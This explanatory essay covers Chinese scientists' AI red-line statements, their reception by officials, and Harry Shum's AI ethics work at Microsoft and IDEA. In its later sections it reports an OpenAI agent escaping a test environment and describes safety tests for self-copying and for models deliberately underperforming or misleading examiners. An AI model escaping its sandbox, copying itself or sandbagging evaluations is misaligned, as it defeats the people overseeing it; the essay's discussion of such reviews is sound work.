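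A month later, Ya-Qin Zhang signed his most radical text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It demands a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names him and Yao among the signatories. Zhang's support for the ban fits awkwardly with his 2024 paper, which looks forward to artificial general intelligence. He can consistently want AI that matches people and oppose AI that far surpasses them, but he would then have to explain how developers could stop between the two.

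### How officials received the statements

On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee. Officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The notice does not name these officials, and it comes from the organisers, who had an interest in reporting a warm reception. Officials could also easily be polite to a visiting Turing Award winner without supporting the proposals. Hi-Network's *Western and Chinese researchers identify red lines to prevent AI existential risks* takes the officials' attendance as a hint of tacit government support. Their attendance does suggest that the government was content for the meeting to happen, but not that it accepted the proposals.

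The scientists met senior officials again on 24 July 2025, when Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, received Geoffrey Hinton and other experts during the IDAIS meeting in the city. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes them as guests of the World AI Conference, a large annual event that opened two days later, so the reception may have been separate from the IDAIS meeting. Chen called AI a strategic priority for Shanghai's development.

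The Shanghai signatures are better evidence of a connection. Two signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. On 26 July, the day after the IDAIS meeting ended, CAICT's president led the release of updated safety commitments for Chinese AI companies, the technology news site IT Home reported. The update added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier AI risks to the December 2024 version. One day was too short for the statement to have shaped the commitments. But IDAIS does reach people at an institute that helps write the Chinese industry's rules, and they may have carried ideas between the two groups.

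CAICT's president released the commitments at a session of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traces CnAISDA to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. It argues that AI safety became a legitimate subject for policy partly because senior Chinese figures took part in international forums and declarations, such as the Bletchley summit and the 2023 extinction statement. Ya-Qin Zhang signed that statement, which is the best evidence that one of the three men helped to change policy, although he shares the credit with several others. Carnegie adds that safety still came second to economic growth.

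### Similar words

Later official statements sound much like the scientists' own. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency-response systems. The Venice signatories had asked for early-warning thresholds and emergency plans less than two years earlier.

But Chinese diplomats were using this language before IDAIS existed. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that the world needed risk warning and response mechanisms. According to MIRI, he also said that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments, and he compared unregulated AI to a runaway horse. Xinhua's commentary on Xi's speech three years later used the same comparison. Xi's wording is at least as close to Zhang's as it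 is to the Venice statement. MIRI, an American institute that warns about superintelligence, compiled the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample of Chinese policy.

The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, is a closer match. Its first version, from September 2024, described AI that copies itself and seeks power as a future danger, six months after the Beijing signatories had drawn red lines against both. But AI researchers abroad had been writing about these dangers for well over a decade, so officials could have learned of them elsewhere. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The Shanghai signatories had written much the same, but the essay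 and the statement could have drawn on the same published experiments.

A Chinese regulation would be better evidence of IDAIS's influence if it included a more unusual proposal, such as requiring developers to spend a third of their research budget on safety or making market access depend on an international audit. The general aim of keeping AI under control could have come from many other sources.

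### Other explanations

Even if scientists did persuade the government, they may not have been the Microsoft Research Asia alumni. Other prominent people signed the same statements, and nobody outside the government can tell whose signatures mattered. Yao, a Turing Award winner, convened IDAIS with Ya-Qin Zhang. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, and Yi Zeng has served on the UN's advisory body on AI. Xue and Zeng warned of existential risk at an event in the US Capitol in April 2026, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements and presumably knows the diplomats better than any computer scientist does.

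The state also has its own reasons. The party puts great weight on political and social control, so it would object to uncontrollable software even without academics' warnings. Other countries had set up AI safety institutes, and China needed a body that could deal with them. Incidents abroad may also have mattered, such as an OpenAI agent breaking out of its test environment in the same month as Xi's speech.

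The signatories do not represent any government. They can agree on a legal compact over a weekend partly because none of them has to enforce it or explain it to a legislature. This freedom makes the meetings useful because it lets scientists explore positions that diplomats cannot yet take. But their agreement is poor evidence that the two governments are close to agreeing, and the London proposals in particular depend on laws and exchanges of information that only governments can arrange.

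## Harry Shum on AI ethics, at Microsoft and at IDEA

Harry Shum has spoken mostly about AI ethics, a subject he took up as head of Microsoft's AI and Research group, which had about 7,500 scientists and engineers in 2017. His comments on irresponsible AI applied to some of the products he oversaw. He was responsible for the search engine Bing, the voice assistant Cortana and all of Microsoft Research, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Heung-Yeung (Harry) Shum FREng*.

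### Principles first, laws later

In 2017 Shum wrote that users of an AI tool should be able to understand how it works and what data it relies on, as Xconomy's *Microsoft Paints Picture of Helpful A.I., Deployed to Benefit Humans* reported. He also wanted such tools to be as free of bias as possible, a point he repeated to computer science graduates in Seattle the following year, according to GeekWire (2018).

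In January 2018, Microsoft published *The Future Computed*, a short book on AI and society. Shum and Brad Smith, the company's president and chief lawyer, explained in a blog post of the same name that they wrote only the foreword and their teams wrote the rest. The book is best known for six principles. An AI system should treat people fairly, work reliably and safely, protect people's data, be usable by everyone, be understandable, and have people who answer for what it does.

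In the foreword, Smith and Shum thought that AI had to mature before anyone could write rules for it. Society would then agree on principles, companies would work out good practice, and governments would legislate last, in more than a couple of years but less than two decades. Ya-Qin Zhang attributes much the same order to engineers in general and thinks it may cause regulation to come too late. But Smith and Shum also called it "unrealistic and even misguided" to think that ethical principles would make new laws unnecessary. Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI* (2018) noted that this discussion was then taking place largely within the technology industry.

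Loss of control comes up briefly in the chapter on principles, which opens with several questions, including how people can keep control of increasingly powerful machines. The answers, given under reliability, are that developers should test systems in unexpected conditions and decide how a failing system should hand control to a person. This makes sense for a driverless car in heavy snow, but it assumes that the system will hand over control when its designers want it to.

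Shum made his best-known remark at a conference in San Francisco on 25 March 2019, when he said that the industry needed to "engineer responsibility into the very fabric of the technology". He admitted that the industry had already failed to foresee some flaws and abuses. MIT Technology Review's *Tech companies must anticipate the looming risks as AI gets creative* gives two examples, face recognition software that often misidentifies people with dark skin and Chinese surveillance cameras that use such software to monitor Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim minority. The article doesn't make clear whether Shum chose these examples himself.

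He said Microsoft had improved its own software by adding altered photographs to its databases, with more variety in skin colour, eyebrows and lighting. This is a sensible remedy for misidentification, but it does not address surveillance and may make it worse, because a more accurate camera is better at tracking people.

Shum conceded that companies could not solve these problems by regulating themselves. Cosmic Log's *Microsoft to add AI ethics to product checklist* (2019) reported that Microsoft would "one day very soon" add an ethics review to the privacy, security and accessibility checks it runs before releasing a product. Some Microsoft employees had recently petitioned against a contract to supply the military with augmented reality equipment. SiliconANGLE's *AI's big challenge* (2019) reported that when an audience member asked about the company's position, Shum replied that it "absolutely"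 would offer its technology to the American military.

### How Aether worked

By then Microsoft already had an ethics committee, Aether, short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Brad Smith founded it with Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, who chaired it. *Aether Committee*, on Horvitz's website, and Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* date it to 2016, but another Microsoft page dates it to 2017. Horvitz's website also lists 2017 as the committee's first year, so the founders probably agreed on it in 2016 and began work a year later.

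None of these accounts names Shum as a founder, chair or member. Horvitz's AI laboratory was part of Shum's group, but the ethics panel reported directly to chief executive Satya Nadella, according to Xconomy. Shum publicly promoted the principles and ran a group that had to apply them.

The members were senior Microsoft people from engineering, research, consulting and the legal department. In 2017 one of Aether's working groups proposed criteria for "sensitive" uses of AI. A product or service was sensitive if its use or misuse had a significant probability of causing one of these harms:

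- serious physical or psychological injury to someone
- damage to a person's legal position or opportunities, including access to credit, jobs and housing
- restriction of human rights

A sensitive project was supposed to go to a review committee before release. Reviewers with different expertise studied it, compared it with earlier cases and wrote guidance for the product team. They passed new or difficult cases to the full Aether committee, which took unresolved questions to Microsoft's senior leadership, often with several options and the drawbacks of each.

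The Aether committee advised Microsoft's executives, who made the decisions. According to Horvitz's website, reviews led Microsoft to turn down or restrict some customers' projects where the risks were high. The website does not list the customers or how often executives ignored the advice, so an outsider can't judge how much difference the committee made. In 2019 Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI, which took over the reviews and wrote rules that product teams had to follow.

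### Explainability at Tsinghua

In March 2020, just after leaving Microsoft, Shum became an adjunct professor at Tsinghua University. He accepted the post online from Seattle and gave a lecture called "Engineering Responsible AI". According to Tsinghua's announcement, he complained that people who built and sold AI had not always thought through its effects on society, such as unfairness.

Much of the lecture was about explainability, the ability to find out why a system reached a decision. Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, reported that he argued accuracy alone is not enough, because people who can't see how a model works don't know when to trust it. A doctor can do little with a bare diagnosis of flu, and is helped much more by knowing that the model treated a headache as strong evidence for flu, sneezing as weaker evidence, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against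 it.

Shum also described a method, developed by Rich Caruana and others at Microsoft, for examining a model whose owner keeps its workings secret. Researchers train a second, simpler model to imitate the secret one. They can read the simpler model, and by comparing it with actual outcomes they may discover where the original goes wrong.

In one passage, the newspaper reports Shum as saying that explanations are most likely to damage users' trust. Microsoft's *The Future Computed* contains almost the same passage with the opposite meaning, so the newspaper probably garbled it. The similarity also suggests that Shum's first lecture on the subject after leaving Microsoft largely restated Microsoft's position in Chinese.

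Shum later moderated a panel on the ethics of new technologies with the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan and Horvitz. The Chinese journal Science & Technology Review published the discussion in 2021. Shum's job was to ask the questions, so the panel is better evidence of his interest and contacts than of his views.

### What IDEA works on

IDEA, Shum's institute in Shenzhen, does applied research for industry. Its handbook for its November 2025 conference lists centres for finance, computer vision and robotics, basic software, and "multimodal intelligence and security", as well as a branch for drones and other low-flying aircraft. IDEA has set up joint laboratories with companies such as the delivery firm Meituan, and a Shenzhen company that develops secure computing grew out of its research. The handbook names corporate partners but gives no budget,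 so it's hard to tell how much IDEA depends on them and how much on public money. Shum has also chaired the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and the founding president of its Guangzhou campus was on the conference programme.

There is no sign that IDEA has a programme on AI ethics, or on AI safety in the sense of preventing loss of control. Neither subject appears among the research centres in the handbook or in the titles of the six forums at the 2025 conference. The forums covered innovation, software engineering, AI for business customers, start-ups, robots and new kinds of research institution. Gao Wen, who had written about the possibly catastrophic consequences of artificial general intelligence, was listed for the innovation forum.

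Shum spoke for nearly three hours at the next conference, on 24 November 2026. Zhidongxi's *欢迎黄仁勋归来！* (2026) ("Welcome back, Jensen Huang!") reports much about robots but nothing about ethics or governance. Shum was struck by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy's remark that about a billion people had used large AI models but perhaps only 5,000 had access to the most advanced ones. Shum added that he might not be one of the 5,000. In the published accounts, he then moved on to the opportunities for new software without asking how the public could supervise technology that so few people have seen.

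IDEA's security centre works on protecting data. It showed a prototype device, with parts costing less than 1,000 yuan (about $150), that removes private details from a document before an AI model in the cloud receives it. The device also keeps passwords on the user's equipment, according to QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site. This protects a person using an agent from the online services the agent contacts, but gives other people much less protection from the agent.

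IDEA's programming language, MoonBit, is more relevant to AI safety. It can run AI-written code in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can access. An AI system can also supply a mathematical proof that its code does what the programmer specified, and a separate tool checks the proof. The scientists who drew up the Beijing red lines listed proofs among the ways a developer might show that a system is safe. But a proof of this kind shows only that the code meets its specification, so a program for breaking into a bank could also pass the check.

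### A loan application, reviewed twice

Suppose a bank trains a model on past customers' records to decide who gets a loan. Of the applicants who would have repaid, the model wrongly rejects 10 percent of city residents and 25 percent of rural migrants. If migrants make up a tenth of these applicants, the overall error rate is 11.5 percent. That is close to the rate for city residents, so a manager who checks only the average will not notice that migrants are wrongly rejected two and a half times as often.

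An ethics review ought to catch this. Under Aether's criteria, the project would go to reviewers because it affects access to credit, and they would compare error rates across groups. They might well find that the bank had few migrants among its past customers. More data would help, as it did with Microsoft's photographs, but it is harder to get because the bank has no repayment records for people it turned away.

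The reviewers would also look at how the staff use the scores. *The Future Computed* gives the example of a score that means a 70 percent risk of default. If loan officers read it as "bad risk" and refuse everyone who has it, 300 of every thousand people they refuse would have repaid. Finally, the reviewers would expect the bank to give applicants reasons for a refusal and to make somebody answerable for it.

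A safety review would add almost nothing here. A model that only scores applications can't copy itself or attack a network, so it would pass, and the reviewers would have no reason to consider the migrants.

Now suppose the bank replaces the model with an agent built on a frontier model. The agent reads documents, writes to applicants and works inside the bank's systems. It passes the ethics review because it treats migrants fairly and gives clear reasons. But the underlying model may also be able to break into the bank's software or help someone misuse biology, the dangers that the IDAIS signatories described in London. The ethics reviewers would probably miss both, because they tested how the agent handles loans.

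Safety reviewers would test what else the model can do by instructing it to attack a copy of the bank's network, giving it an opportunity to copy itself to another computer, and looking for signs that it deliberately does worse when it recognises a test. The last check also matters for fairness, because a model that can mislead its examiners could justify a refusal with acceptable reasons unrelated to the real ones. Shum's method of training a simple imitation would capture only the behaviour that researchers had seen.

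Aether's threshold is also better suited to loan decisions than to rare disasters. Under it, a use is sensitive if harm has a "significant probability". Few reviewers would call a one-in-100,000 chance significant, but a one-in-100,000 chance of an accident that would kill a million people amounts to ten deaths on average.

### Whether the habits carry over

Even so, a company that has learned to review its products for fairness may find it easier to review them for danger, because it already has people whose job is to raise objections, a record of earlier cases and a route to the top executives. Aether is the best evidence. After it handed the routine reviews to the new office, its experts studied GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, before its general release and gave the product teams guidance months in advance. Shum had left Microsoft by then, so the credit belongs to Horvitz and his colleagues.

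Explainability can serve both purposes too. Science and Technology Daily describes a model that correctly distinguished wolves from huskies in five of six pictures, but by relying on snow in the background. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a model behaves well only during tests has a similar problem, since correct answers don't show why the model gave them.

Timing and authority are harder to carry over. Aether's reviews came before release, which can be too late. The OpenAI agent that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out during a test. The Venice signatories wanted states to be able to require developers to get independent experts' approval before continuing training. Aether's members worked for Microsoft and could only advise. This weakness is tolerable with loans, because a bank that ignores good advice can later correct its model and compensate the people it refused.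 But if a developer ignores a warning about a dangerous model and lets anyone download it, nobody can recall the copies.
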